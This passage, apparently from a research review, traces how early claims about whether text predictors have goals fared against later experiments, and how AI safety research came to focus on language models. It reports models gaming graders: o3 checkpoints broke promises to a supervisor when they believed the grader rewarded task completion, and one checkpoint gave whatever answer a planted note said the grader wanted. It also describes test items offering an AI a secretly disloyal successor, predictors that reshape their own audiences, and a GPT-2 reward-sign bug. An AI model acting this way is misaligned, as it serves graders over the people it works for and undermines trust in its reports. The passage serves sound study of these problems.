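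A rival account from 2023 compares a model such as GPT-4 to an "intelligence forklift". On this view, about 99.9 percent of the computation goes into predicting fixed text, which gives the model no opportunity to act. An agent that trades shares is such a model with small additions, such as instructions and some training on feedback. This account fits the history better than the idea that agency produces intelligence. But a training stage's share of the computation is a poor measure of its importance, because a small amount of further training can determine how a system uses everything it learned earlier. The figure also describes models of GPT-4's generation and is little guide to later ones trained with much more reinforcement learning.

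### Right for which reasons

A forecast that comes true supports the reasoning behind it only if that reasoning explains what happened. Branwen's economic argument is supported in this way, because he said people would remove the human from the loop to save time and get results, and developers have plainly been doing so. His argument about learning is supported in part, since rewards did improve systems that had already learned a great deal. But a reader who relied on it in 2018 would have expected systems that choose their own data and experiments to become generally capable first, and would have been surprised by GPT-3.

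Karnofsky does worse by the same standard, even though the first widely used general systems answered questions and left people to act on the answers. He believed tools would be safe from deception because he assumed people would design the program by hand and find it easy to read. A neural network trained on text is neither designed by hand nor easy to read, so the success of chatbots as products does not support his argument about safety.

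The same caution applies to those who expected agents. Companies built agents because customers wanted work done, so their existence does not show whether a capable system will protect itself or seek resources for its own ends. Answering that question requires examining trained models.

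## Experiments on trained models that test the early claims

A news site can get better at predicting its readers' clicks by learning more about them, or by driving away the readers whose clicks are hardest to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested which kinds of training lead a predictor to change its audience. They had presented an early version at a workshop in 2019, the same year Byrnes posted about manipulative predictions. One of their worries was the self-fulfilling prophecies that Armstrong and O'Rourke had described.

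The task determines whether a predictor would score better by changing its data, but whether it learns to do so also depends on how people train it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the learner would not learn to act on it, even with unlimited ability and experience. Their experiments looked for changes in training that would reveal a hidden incentive.

### A predictor made of two numbers

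In their simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both numbers average zero, and the loss is the squared error. The learner consists only of its two predictions, which training adjusts. If its prediction for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step, so a bad prediction now makes the next step easier.

If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero for each gives an average loss of 2 per step. A learner that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for the second number has an average loss of about 1.25, because the first number becomes perfectly predictable. The intended answer is still two zeros, and a learner fails the test if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number.

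Ordinary gradient descent passed because it uses only the error on the current step. On that step, 0.5 is a worse prediction than zero, so gradient descent keeps pushing the prediction back down. Interstice had argued this in reply to Byrnes, and it follows from the missing term in the gradient.

The same kind of learner often failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many copies in parallel. At regular intervals, this method replaces the worst fifth of the copies with duplicates of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. If one copy drifts above 0.5 by chance, its loss falls and the method may duplicate it, even though the copy's own training never rewarded the drift. Failures were more common with more frequent replacement and in larger populations, where such chance drift is more likely.

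Another test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but loses a full point in the next. Krueger and colleagues set the algorithms to count only the current round's points, so they should have defected. A basic reinforcement learning algorithm defected, but with population-based training it often cooperated.

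Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, failed in three of five runs even without a population of copies, cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. A learner that tends to repeat its moves mostly cooperates after cooperating and defects after defecting, which makes cooperation look more profitable than it is. Kosoy's imaginary predictor made a similar mistake by treating the effect of its own predictions as a fact about the world.

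Krueger and colleagues also tried to reduce the unwanted behaviour by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefited from any sacrifice it made. In both tests this reduced it to nearly the level of ordinary training, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

The tests support the claim that ordinary predictive training does not teach a system to steer what it predicts. They also show that a developer could accidentally remove this protection, for example by training several versions of a chatbot on conversations with their own users and keeping whichever version predicted its users best. But a learner made of two numbers is too small to contain a mesa-optimizer, so the tests don't show whether a large network might plan for reasons that training never rewarded.

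### A news site that changes its readers

The simulated news site had several types of reader and several types of article. At each step, a reader arrived, a small neural network predicted which type of article they would click, and the site put that type at the top. Readers became more interested in the topic of the top article. Each type of reader visited more often if they liked the top article and less often if they didn't.

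Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader remained. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate. Below that level, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training at the same accuracy.

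The simulated readers also changed under ordinary training, because the simulation's rules guaranteed it. The predictor influenced them without having learned to, much as Armstrong's simulated oracle pushed its world to an extreme without comparing outcomes. This is evidence against the idea that a predictor without goals must be harmless, but only to the extent that real readers resemble the simulated ones. Moving the recommenders between environments did not work well in this experiment.

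### Byrnes's question about language models

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of Byrnes's 2019 question, whether Transformer-based language models make manipulative predictions. Such a test could put a language model in a loop where one answer leads to easy training text and another leads to difficult text. The experimenters would then swap which answer leads to the easy text and check whether the model switches its answer to match.

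The closest evidence comes from 2019 experiments on how software selects words using GPT-2's predictions. GPT-2 produced dull, repetitive text when the software looked for the most probable continuation, and better text when the software drew words at random according to the model's probabilities. This fits interstice's answer to the pyrite problem. But the experiments don't test Byrnes's main worry, because nothing GPT-2 produced in them affected its later training.

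Krueger's results give some reason to expect a reassuring answer for a model that learns only by gradient descent, but much less reason if developers also select among versions of the model or if it is large enough to reason about its own situation.

### Stories about AI in the training text

A base model could also do harm without influencing its data, by imitating the AI systems that appear in its training text. Some of that text is science fiction, and some is AI safety research that describes in detail how an AI might deceive people.

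In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text matters. They compared four language models that differed only in their training text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI and of sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, which affected 9.3 percent of the main training data. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced important decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

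Tice and colleagues then gave each model 4,174 questions. Each question described a situation facing an AI assistant and offered two actions, including a harmful one that would be useful for many different goals. In one question, the AI has to design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The invented documents covered 2,671 of these situations, and Tice and colleagues held back the rest to see whether any effect would spread to them.

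| What the model read about AI | Harmful choices, situations in the documents | Harmful choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary amount, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary amount, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

In the strongest result, shown in the last row, documents about well-behaved AI greatly reduced harmful choices, even in situations the documents never mentioned. The same model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote all the questions, so a shared style could explain part of the effect. Byrnes had thought it impossible to remove every mention of AI, and the blocklist did not do so, but removing most of the discussion was enough to change the model's choices.

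The evidence that bad examples cause bad behaviour is weaker. A model that chose at random would take the harmful action half the time, so average rates of 45 and 51 percent could come from a model with no consistent tendency, or from one that strongly favoured the harmful action in about half the situations. Adding documents about badly behaved AI made no difference in situations the documents did not cover.

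### Whether a harmful prediction is a goal

Tice and colleagues describe their questions as measuring how a model predicts that an "AI assistant" will behave. A base model that picks the disloyal successor may simply have learned how AI systems behave in stories, just as a novelist can predict that a character will poison his uncle without wanting anyone poisoned. The test does not show that the model has represented the consequences of its choice or prefers them, which Ngo and colleagues' definition of a goal requires. It therefore provides little evidence for or against the claim that pure predictors have no goals.

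The claim that they are harmless holds up less well. If software carries out whatever action the model predicts, as in the simple loop that turns a predictor into an agent, a prediction that the AI will deceive its developers leads to actual deception, even if the model was only continuing a story. The experiment does not test Cohen and Hutter's argument that an imitated human author could not write a plan that would work, because the questions supplied the plans.

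Later training does not necessarily erase what a model learned from such text. Tice and colleagues further trained all four models on the same 2.15 million example conversations, then on the same 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They used no reinforcement learning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose earlier training included text about well-behaved AI chose harmful actions 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

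After the further training, the model that had first been trained on extra stories about bad AI made fewer harmful choices than the one first trained only on ordinary text. This result does not fit a simple account in which models copy their training text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. They also found that adding good examples only in the last tenth of the base model's training gave most of the benefit, and that this kind of intervention reduced average performance on seven common tests of ability by at most 4 percentage points.

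These small models answered multiple-choice questions, which is very different from a large model working for hours with access to a company's computers. Still, what the training text said about AI affected the results a good deal, and the early debates about predictors rarely considered it.

### Learning what the grader wants

In reinforcement learning with a grader, an automatic process that scores a model's work, the model may learn to do the task or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right things, it is impossible to tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

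Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader. The researchers came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents written like ordinary web text. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, while the other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

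A model that follows its developers should break the promise more often when it believes that leadership wants the task finished, while a model that seeks reward should do so when it believes that the grader wants that.

Højmark and colleagues used documents because a capable model might disbelieve a strange statement in its instructions or recognise it as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated an open conflict between a grader and a user as a test and sided with the user.

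They applied the method to checkpoints (saved versions) from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

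The later checkpoint broke the promise close to 87 percent of the time before it read any documents. After it read documents saying that the grader valued honesty but leadership wanted the task finished, the rate fell to 9 percent. For the earlier checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the repeated mention of promises reminded the model to be honest, so the difference between the two copies is more informative than either rate alone.

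They found a similar trend in morally neutral choices, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader's supposed preferences more closely, though the size of the trend varied. When the documents instead described a conflict between two other authorities, the checkpoints' choices changed comparatively little, so greater obedience to anything they read does not fully explain the trend.

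Some checkpoints also wrote down their reasons. When asked for an odd number, one late checkpoint found a note showing that the grader rewarded even numbers, and it gave an even number. Højmark and colleagues picked this example because it was striking, but in their targeted tests two checkpoints mentioned graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts.

This supports the old expectation that reinforcement learning produces agents, meaning systems that choose outputs for their expected effects. But the effect here is only a grader's approval, and a model can seek that without also seeking survival or resources, which Omohundro predicted powerful systems would seek. It might seek approval for its own sake or to protect some other objective from training. The second possibility most worried Hubinger and colleagues in 2019. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both, and their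 method does not distinguish them.

They also examined gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The belief that a grader preferred something shifted the unmodified model's behaviour towards it by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points for a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. Training that rewards one kind of cheating therefore seems to strengthen a more general tendency to do what graders prefer.

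### A failed replication

The o3 results compare less reinforcement learning with more. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after this stage, permits a more direct comparison. The LessWrong user vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the result on those checkpoints during a training course, and the effect did not appear. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as running the code, decides the reward.)

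vigji's course project is weaker evidence than a large study by two organisations, and a test can miss an effect for many reasons. But anyone can inspect vigji's code and data, whereas only OpenAI has the o3 checkpoints. The safest reading is that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking but does not always do so, which makes it important to know what determines the result.

### Why a trait spreads

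One possibility is the variety of the training. *Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post, explores this with a toy model. Suppose a system reasons about its reward with probability *p* and otherwise relies on habits that suit the task. Its expected reward is then

*p* × (average reward when it reasons about reward) + (1 − *p*) × (average reward when it does not)

If reasoning about reward scores higher than task-specific habits, training increases *p*. Training also improves those habits, which may come to score as well while *p* is still tiny. With a single task, either can win. With thousands of tasks, a habit of working out what the grader will reward may help on all of them, while a trick for one puzzle usually helps only with that puzzle. Under these assumptions, enough variety lets reward-seeking take over even if it was very rare at first. The toy formula that Hubinger and colleagues published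 in 2019 favoured internal search for much the same reason. Developers want models that can do many kinds of work, so if the post is right about variety, ordinary development would make reward-seeking more likely.

The post warns readers not to take the details too seriously. It also notes that, in the extreme case, a system could memorise a good action for every training task without having any concept of reward.

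Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) makes such arguments more measurable. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, checked the framework on several training pipelines and models.

A trait can also spread without helping at all. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training (2026)* uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe evolution. In its simplest form, the equation is

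change in a trait's average level = covariance of the trait with reward ÷ average reward

Suppose a model writes ten answers, and four of them mention the grader. Three of those four pass a test, but only two of the other six do. If the next version of the model reproduced only the five answers that passed, the share mentioning the grader would rise from 40 to 60 percent. This would happen whether mentioning the grader helped answers pass or merely accompanied better answers. In the paper's simulation, traits correlated with high reward became more common and those correlated with low reward became rarer, as the equation predicts. The paper then tests the equation on small language models.

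This makes it harder to infer a model's goal from its reward alone. Developers may reward only correct code and still get a model that reasons about graders, if that reasoning happened to occur alongside correct code early in training.

### What the predictor brings to reinforcement learning

A trait can spread in this way only if the model shows it at least occasionally. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that rewards can act only on the behaviour and motivations that a model tries out. What it tries depends heavily on its earlier training.

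*Beam Model Technical Report (2026)* provides some evidence on the early claims, citing recent industry reports that most safety-relevant behaviour is already present before reinforcement learning begins, when a model has had only predictive training and fine-tuning on example answers. The Beam team predicted how reinforcement learning would change each behaviour, based on how common the behaviour was beforehand and how much better it scored under the reward than the alternatives. After fitting one constant to a single run, they predicted the gains in each component of the reward across 318 runs, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the results. They could also predict whether a given reward would amplify or suppress a type of misbehaviour.

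The simplest such equation adds a fixed amount to a behaviour's log-odds (the logarithm of the probability that it occurs divided by the probability that it does not) with each batch of training. If that amount is 0.01, a behaviour that starts at 10 percent will reach 50 percent after about 220 batches, while an equally rewarded one that starts at 1 percent will reach only 8 percent. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes this kind of effect as the rich getting richer.

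This evidence suggests that a model's behaviour after reinforcement learning depends a good deal on how it tended to behave as a predictor, an influence that researchers who studied only rewards would have missed.

But reinforcement learning can also take a model beyond its starting point. Koller's *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studied why some models' written reasoning turns into strange or apparently nonsensical language. Koller proved that training on verifiable rewards allows this drift to continue without limit, whereas fine-tuning on examples does not. In experiments, the drift appeared when models learned reasoning tasks that the base model could not solve. Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation is safe depends on a system staying close to what people would do. Koller's result suggests that this argument may not hold after reinforcement learning on hard problems.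 It also suggests that developers could not simply forbid the drift, because limiting it also limits the reward.

### Two kinds of training in one model

Most of these experiments involve both predictive training and reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues changed o3's beliefs by training it further to predict documents, but reinforcement learning had affected how the model acted on those beliefs. If a model breaks a promise because it believes a grader will reward doing so, the result depends on both stages, and their contributions can't sensibly be separated into percentages.

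Even a base model no longer learns only from human writing. Tice and colleagues used other models, including GPT-5 Mini and a reasoning version of Olmo 3, to write almost 15 million of their training documents. Those models had been trained with reinforcement learning, so a network trained only to predict text was partly learning to predict their output. Any model trained on recent web text has the same problem to a smaller extent. GPT-2 predates this problem, but it was too weak to be very informative about present-day predictors.

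A cleaner experiment would start with several predictors trained on different text about AI, then give each one different amounts of reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues varied the text but used no reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues varied the amount of reinforcement learning, but all their o3 checkpoints came from the same run. Combining the two would take a lot of computing, since each of Tice's pretraining runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, for a model much smaller than the ones people are worried about.

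## What safety researchers published on language models before 2020

Nearly all the experiments that use language models to test the early claims date from the 2020s, but this alone does not show that safety researchers neglected these models before then. They would have neglected them if they paid them less attention than other AI researchers did, or less than the models available at the time allowed.

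### Measuring neglect

One possible measure compares two shares for the years 2016 to 2019:

relative attention = (language-model papers ÷ all papers in AI safety) ÷ (language-model papers ÷ all papers in machine learning)

If, hypothetically, 3 percent of safety papers and 6 percent of machine learning papers were about language models, the ratio would be 0.5, meaning that safety researchers gave the subject half as much attention as their colleagues did. Comparing shares is fairer than comparing totals because safety research was tiny. Almost 16,000 people submitted papers to the machine learning conference NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) in 2019, while the fullest list of technical safety research has 92 papers for that year.

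The available counts for machine learning as a whole are only roughly suitable. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) tracks preprints in seven fields, including "computation and language", mostly from 2015 to 2020. That field includes much besides language models, such as translation and grammar, and many papers on language models appear under machine learning instead. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) uses software to sort papers into topics and labels each topic with the field where it is most common. This is good for following trends, but a topic in the language field may have nothing to do with predicting text.

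The models available at the time also limited what safety researchers could publish. GPT-2 existed for less than a quarter of the period from 2016 to 2019. Before it, a safety researcher could have trained a small text predictor like Karpathy's or, from June 2018, used the first GPT. Some useful experiments were still possible. In 2017, for example, researchers at OpenAI found that a network trained only to predict product reviews had learned to tell favourable ones from unfavourable ones. A safety researcher could not have had a sensible conversation with such a network, but could have studied what else it represented.

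### What the bibliographies count

Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* came closest to a complete list of safety research. ("TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly.) Riedel and Deibel tried to include every formal publication from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations with an interest in safety, about 360 items, and added about 570 others less systematically. They sorted everything into only two subjects, "technical safety" and "meta safety", which covers forecasting and governance, so finding the share about language models would require going through the entries again.

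The answer would also depend heavily on borderline cases. There were 92 technical papers in 2019, so a disagreement over five of them would change the share by more than five percentage points.

A more serious problem is that Riedel and Deibel kept the list manageable by leaving out papers that researchers would probably have written without any concern about transformative AI. This is a sensible way to find people motivated by safety, but it probably removes more work on language than on, say, decision theory for superintelligent machines, because companies had many other reasons to improve language models. They also excluded blog and forum posts from their main analysis, so the 2019 posts by Byrnes and others would not affect the result.

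Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, used software to group the field's writing by content. One group, which they called "tool alignment", has 593 items, but it mixes work on language models with work on images and robustness. The group sizes also add up to 3,201, although the paper's table of sources lists 2,845 items. For both reasons, a percentage calculated from these figures would be unreliable.

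Other surveys do not separate out work on language models. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) examined 128 papers and found that publication began in earnest around 2015, but sorted them by type, such as reviews and proposals for new methods. Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* concentrates on papers with a conceptual insight and omits or only briefly links to those that mainly improved a score, as much language model research did at the time. The spreadsheet for Shah's weekly Alignment Newsletter could be a starting point for a proper count, though it too reflects what a few people chose to read.

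Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much safety research before 2020 was about language models, so the claim that researchers neglected them is based on impressions and lists of examples.

### What one yearly review included

In 2016 a donor began writing a long yearly review of AI safety research to help others decide which organisations to support. The 2018 edition's entries for three leading institutes (MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI) cover work on topics including oracles, human preferences and video games, but no studies of language models.

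The 2019 edition gave each paper a tag for its subject. There were about twenty tags, including ones for forecasting, politics and reinforcement learning, but none for language. Even so, several items concerned language models or came close:

- OpenAI's decision to release GPT-2 in stages.
- Work by Ought, a small research organisation in San Francisco that studied how to break hard questions into easy ones. People had been answering the easy questions, and Ought tried using GPT-2 instead.
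- An article by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell of OpenAI, which argued that AI safety needed social scientists to study how people judge arguments.
- A paper by Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone on how to publish research that could help people make fake media.
- A proposal for an assistant in the game *Minecraft* that would work out what players wanted from typed requests. The reviewer did not think that concern about alignment had motivated it, but included it because anyone who built the assistant would have to solve some of the same problems.

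These examples cannot replace a statistic, because the reviewer chose what to read with donors in mind and apologised for missing a great deal. A count based on such lists could be misleading, because the review neither described nor listed the clearest example of safety research on a language model from before 2020, which OpenAI had published three months earlier, in September 2019.

### Training GPT-2 on people's choices

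Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They wanted to train it on tasks where people can recognise a good result but cannot write down a rule for one. Their method had four steps:

1. The language model wrote four possible continuations of a text.
2. A person picked the best one.
3. A second network, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the kind of continuation that people picked.
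4. Reinforcement learning adjusted the language model so that its continuations got higher scores.

The reward model treats the scores r₁ to r₄ as a prediction of the person's choice:

P(person picks continuation b) = e^(r_b) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃) + e^(r₄))

If the four continuations score 2, 1, 0 and 0, for example, the predicted probabilities are about 61, 22, 8 and 8 percent. The reward model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice, which is 0.49 if the person picks the first continuation and 2.49 if they pick the last. Language models use the same loss for predicting the next word, so the method uses a second predictor, of human judgement, to train the first.

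In the last step, the language model's reward for writing *y* after the text *x* was not simply the score. It was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

where ρ is the original model's probability for that continuation, π is the new model's and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the new model has made a continuation 400 times as probable as before, it loses about 0.6 points. Without such a penalty, a model rewarded for cheerful text produced strings of exclamation marks and phrases like "easily easily easily". (In 2025 Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argued that this kind of penalty would not reliably control a much more capable system.)

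Ziegler and colleagues tried four tasks:

| Task | Human choices used for training | How often people preferred the result to the original model's |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a story cheerfully | 5,000 | 88% |
| Continue a story with vivid physical description | 5,000 | 86% |
| Summarise a Reddit post | 60,000 | 96% |
| Summarise a news article | 60,000 | 91% |

The two story tasks went well, and using 20,000 human choices instead of 5,000 made almost no difference. People preferred the cheerful model 77 percent of the time to one trained with an automatic classifier of positive text, so their choices contained information that the classifier did not capture.

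The summaries were more troubling because the model mostly copied text instead of summarising it. It copied whole sentences from the original 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news. People still preferred its summaries to ones written by humans 96 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 percent for news. But they preferred the first three sentences of the original text to the model's summaries 55 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 60 percent for news.

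Copying kept most of the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries and found no unsupported statements in 26 and 29 of them respectively, compared with 6 out of 30 in each case for the original model. The people choosing between summaries had been told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some of them also looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. The model therefore learned to produce what these people rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers wanted.

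The judges were not very consistent either. Given four summaries of a Reddit post, two judges picked the same one 46 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random choices and about 61 percent for two of the researchers.

During training, a programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty for departing from the original model. Reversing only the reward would usually have led to gibberish. With both reversed, the model kept writing fluent English, but training pushed it toward the lowest possible score. The judges had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the beginning of the story. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested giving the judges a way to stop the process, like the cord that workers at Toyota can pull to halt a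 production line.

This study examined how to control a language model after predictive training, not whether predictors have goals. It reported an unwanted strategy that resembles the reward-seeking researchers later measured in o3. Safety researchers had therefore begun experimenting on language models within seven months of GPT-2's announcement.

### Why some safety researchers wanted language models

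Ziegler and colleagues gave commercial and safety reasons for their work. For safety, they pointed to three proposals for supervising AI systems that are better than people at a task. In debate, two systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from AI systems that answer parts of it. In recursive reward modelling, people use systems they have already trained to help evaluate the next one. All three depend on people and machines communicating, and people communicate complicated ideas in ordinary language.

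Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who also worked on the GPT-2 study, had proposed debate in May 2018. They hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than exposing one, so that a judge could reach the right answer to a question too hard to answer alone. The proposal needed machines that could argue in words, but none existed, so their experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. In 2019, Irving and Askell suggested that people stand in for the machines so that researchers could study the rules of debate before the technology was ready.

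Even after GPT-2, Ziegler and colleagues thought language models were unlikely to be ready for these methods in general. They cited one encouraging result, also from 2019, by Ethan Perez and colleagues, who found that debate could improve a system's answers to unfamiliar questions if the debaters quoted from a source text instead of composing their own arguments.

Before language models were good enough, at least one group of safety researchers planned to use them to supervise other AI. This plan is part of why language models became a subject of safety research. Unlike Armstrong and Byrnes, these researchers were not worried that a predictor might be dangerous in itself.

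### GPT-2's release as a safety decision

OpenAI initially withheld the full GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or produce spam and abuse in large quantities. It released larger versions in May and August 2019 and the full model in November, and looked for signs of misuse between releases.

Many machine learning researchers reportedly thought OpenAI was showing off. The donor who wrote the yearly reviews doubted that GPT-2 could do much harm, but approved of the attempt to start a discussion about what laboratories should publish. Outside researchers at least partly reproduced the model, and people from OpenAI and MIRI persuaded them not to release their version. MIRI's involvement is notable because it was best known for abstract mathematics about ideal agents.

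OpenAI's release counts as safety research if the term includes research on misuse, but not if it covers only research on AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. OpenAI treated the predictor as dangerous because of what people might do with it, which had also been Karnofsky's main concern about tools.

OpenAI's caution about releasing its models also limited safety research. Until November 2019, people outside OpenAI generally could not study the strongest version of GPT-2. Ziegler and colleagues published their code, but it worked only with a 124-million-parameter model, about a sixth the size of the one in their main experiments.

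### How to interpret a low count

Even if very few safety papers on language models appeared before 2020, that would not be enough to show that safety researchers were uninterested in them.

The weakness of language models is by itself a good explanation for why safety researchers published so little on them from 2016 to 2018. The debate proposal shows that researchers who wanted to work with language had to use something else. Much the same was true of learning from human choices. Ziegler and colleagues noted that earlier work applying this method to modern neural networks had used fairly simple simulated environments, including Atari games. By their account, recent progress in predictive training made it practical to apply the method to language.

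Some of the relevant work was not called safety research. Researchers in language processing had been using human judgements as rewards in translation and conversation since at least 2018, and another group did so for summaries in the same year as OpenAI. OpenAI's penalty for departing from the original model came from earlier papers by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. Riedel and Deibel's rule about motivation would probably exclude most of these papers, because the researchers wanted better translations and chatbots, yet the methods are close to those in OpenAI's study. The rule is hard to apply even to that study, since OpenAI might well have had purely commercial reasons for wanting a model that follows people's preferences.

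A count of publications would also miss unpublished work. In late 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private by default, and in 2019 it spent about $6 million, more than most organisations in the field. There is no particular reason to think that the private work was about language models, but a bibliography would not show whether it was.

Lack of interest becomes a better explanation after February 2019, when GPT-2 gave researchers a model worth studying. Most safety organisations did not publish an experiment on it that year. But ten months is a short time to notice a new technology, change plans and finish a paper, so 2020 would be a fairer test. The data for 2020 are the least reliable, however. Riedel and Deibel found only 50 technical papers from safety organisations that year, down from 73 in 2019, and could not explain the fall. They suggested that the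 pandemic might have reduced output, that researchers might have moved to blog posts, or that many recent papers had not yet reached the list.

### When the subject became central

Research on language models was clearly a major part of AI safety by the end of 2021. OpenAI published a larger and more successful study of summaries in September 2020. DeepMind researchers published a paper on the alignment of "language agents" in March 2021, and in December Anthropic, founded that year, described using a general language assistant as a testbed for alignment research. In early 2022 OpenAI applied the method from its GPT-2 study to GPT-3, producing a model that followed instructions and was a forerunner of ChatGPT.

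Kirchner and colleagues' June 2022 survey of the field cited papers from 2021 and 2022 on aligning language models. These citations are weaker evidence of a shift in the field than a yearly count would be, because a few prominent papers can appear well before most researchers change direction. But by June 2022 three of the leading AI companies had published alignment research specifically on language models, whereas in 2019 the best example came from a single team at OpenAI. The change took nearly three years from the announcement of GPT-2, and about eighteen months from GPT-3.

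## Participants' accounts and rival explanations of the late turn to language models

Participants have explained the late turn to language models in several ways, but mostly after they had learned from GPT-3 how much these models mattered. Researchers paid GPT-3 little attention when it appeared in May 2020. Half a year later, Gwern Branwen recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), they were "scrambling to pontificate about how they had predicted it all along". Statements from before 2020 are better evidence of what people thought then, but there are far fewer of them.

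### Statements made before 2020

The most revealing record is of an October 2013 meeting about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) strategy. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt. Amodei was then doing postdoctoral work in biophysics at Stanford, and Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science there. MIRI (2014) edited and paraphrased the transcript, so the wording may not be exact.

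In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Steinhardt imagined a machine that turns an English question into a formal query and finds the answer in a large database. He said Amodei thought people might well build one, whereas Yudkowsky thought a machine that understood English that well would also have goals. Yudkowsky replied that an oracle without goals might be possible, but would take 50 years of work beyond what Friendly AI required. When Steinhardt summarised this as "safe but too slow", Yudkowsky changed it to "Safe but hard to make".

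His reason was that he expected people and AI systems to build advanced AI together, and he asked how a system without goals could have design goals. Steinhardt and Amodei answered that programmers already used helpful software that had no goals, such as compilers and proof assistants. Their answer has held up well, since GPT-3 could write JavaScript tutorials in which most of the code worked after predictive training alone.

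Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, told jefftk (2017, *Conversation with Dario Amodei*) that the most valuable safety research also helped with present-day problems, and that people could do it like any other machine learning research. His first example was the problem of giving systems the right goals.

In 2019, Byrnes called the safety of self-supervised learning neglected, at a time when he had no reason to defend anyone or assign blame for what happened later. That September, *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) summarised an interview about why Christiano was fairly hopeful. Christiano was working on a method in which people solve hard problems with the help of AI systems, and a new system then learns to do the same work by itself. He thought this research would probably be useful even if human-level AI looked nothing like existing systems.

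Bergal's summary does not mention language models, yet Christiano co-wrote OpenAI's study of GPT-2 that same month. Failing to mention language models in an interview is therefore poor evidence that a person was ignoring them.

### Recollections of the focus on agents

In 2022 a researcher at the company Conjecture published an essay that described models like GPT as "simulators", meaning models that are trained to predict data and can then generate more data of the same kind. Such a model can write a smuggler who plans a route, then have the plan fail because that makes a better story. The smuggler has a goal, but the network could just as easily write a character with the opposite goal. The researcher thought earlier theory had tacitly treated the trained system and the agent as the same thing, which is usually a fair description of systems trained by reinforcement learning.

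The author also thought that safety researchers had given surprisingly little attention to what self-supervised learning would produce if it kept improving. The essay offers three reasons why they had concentrated on agents:

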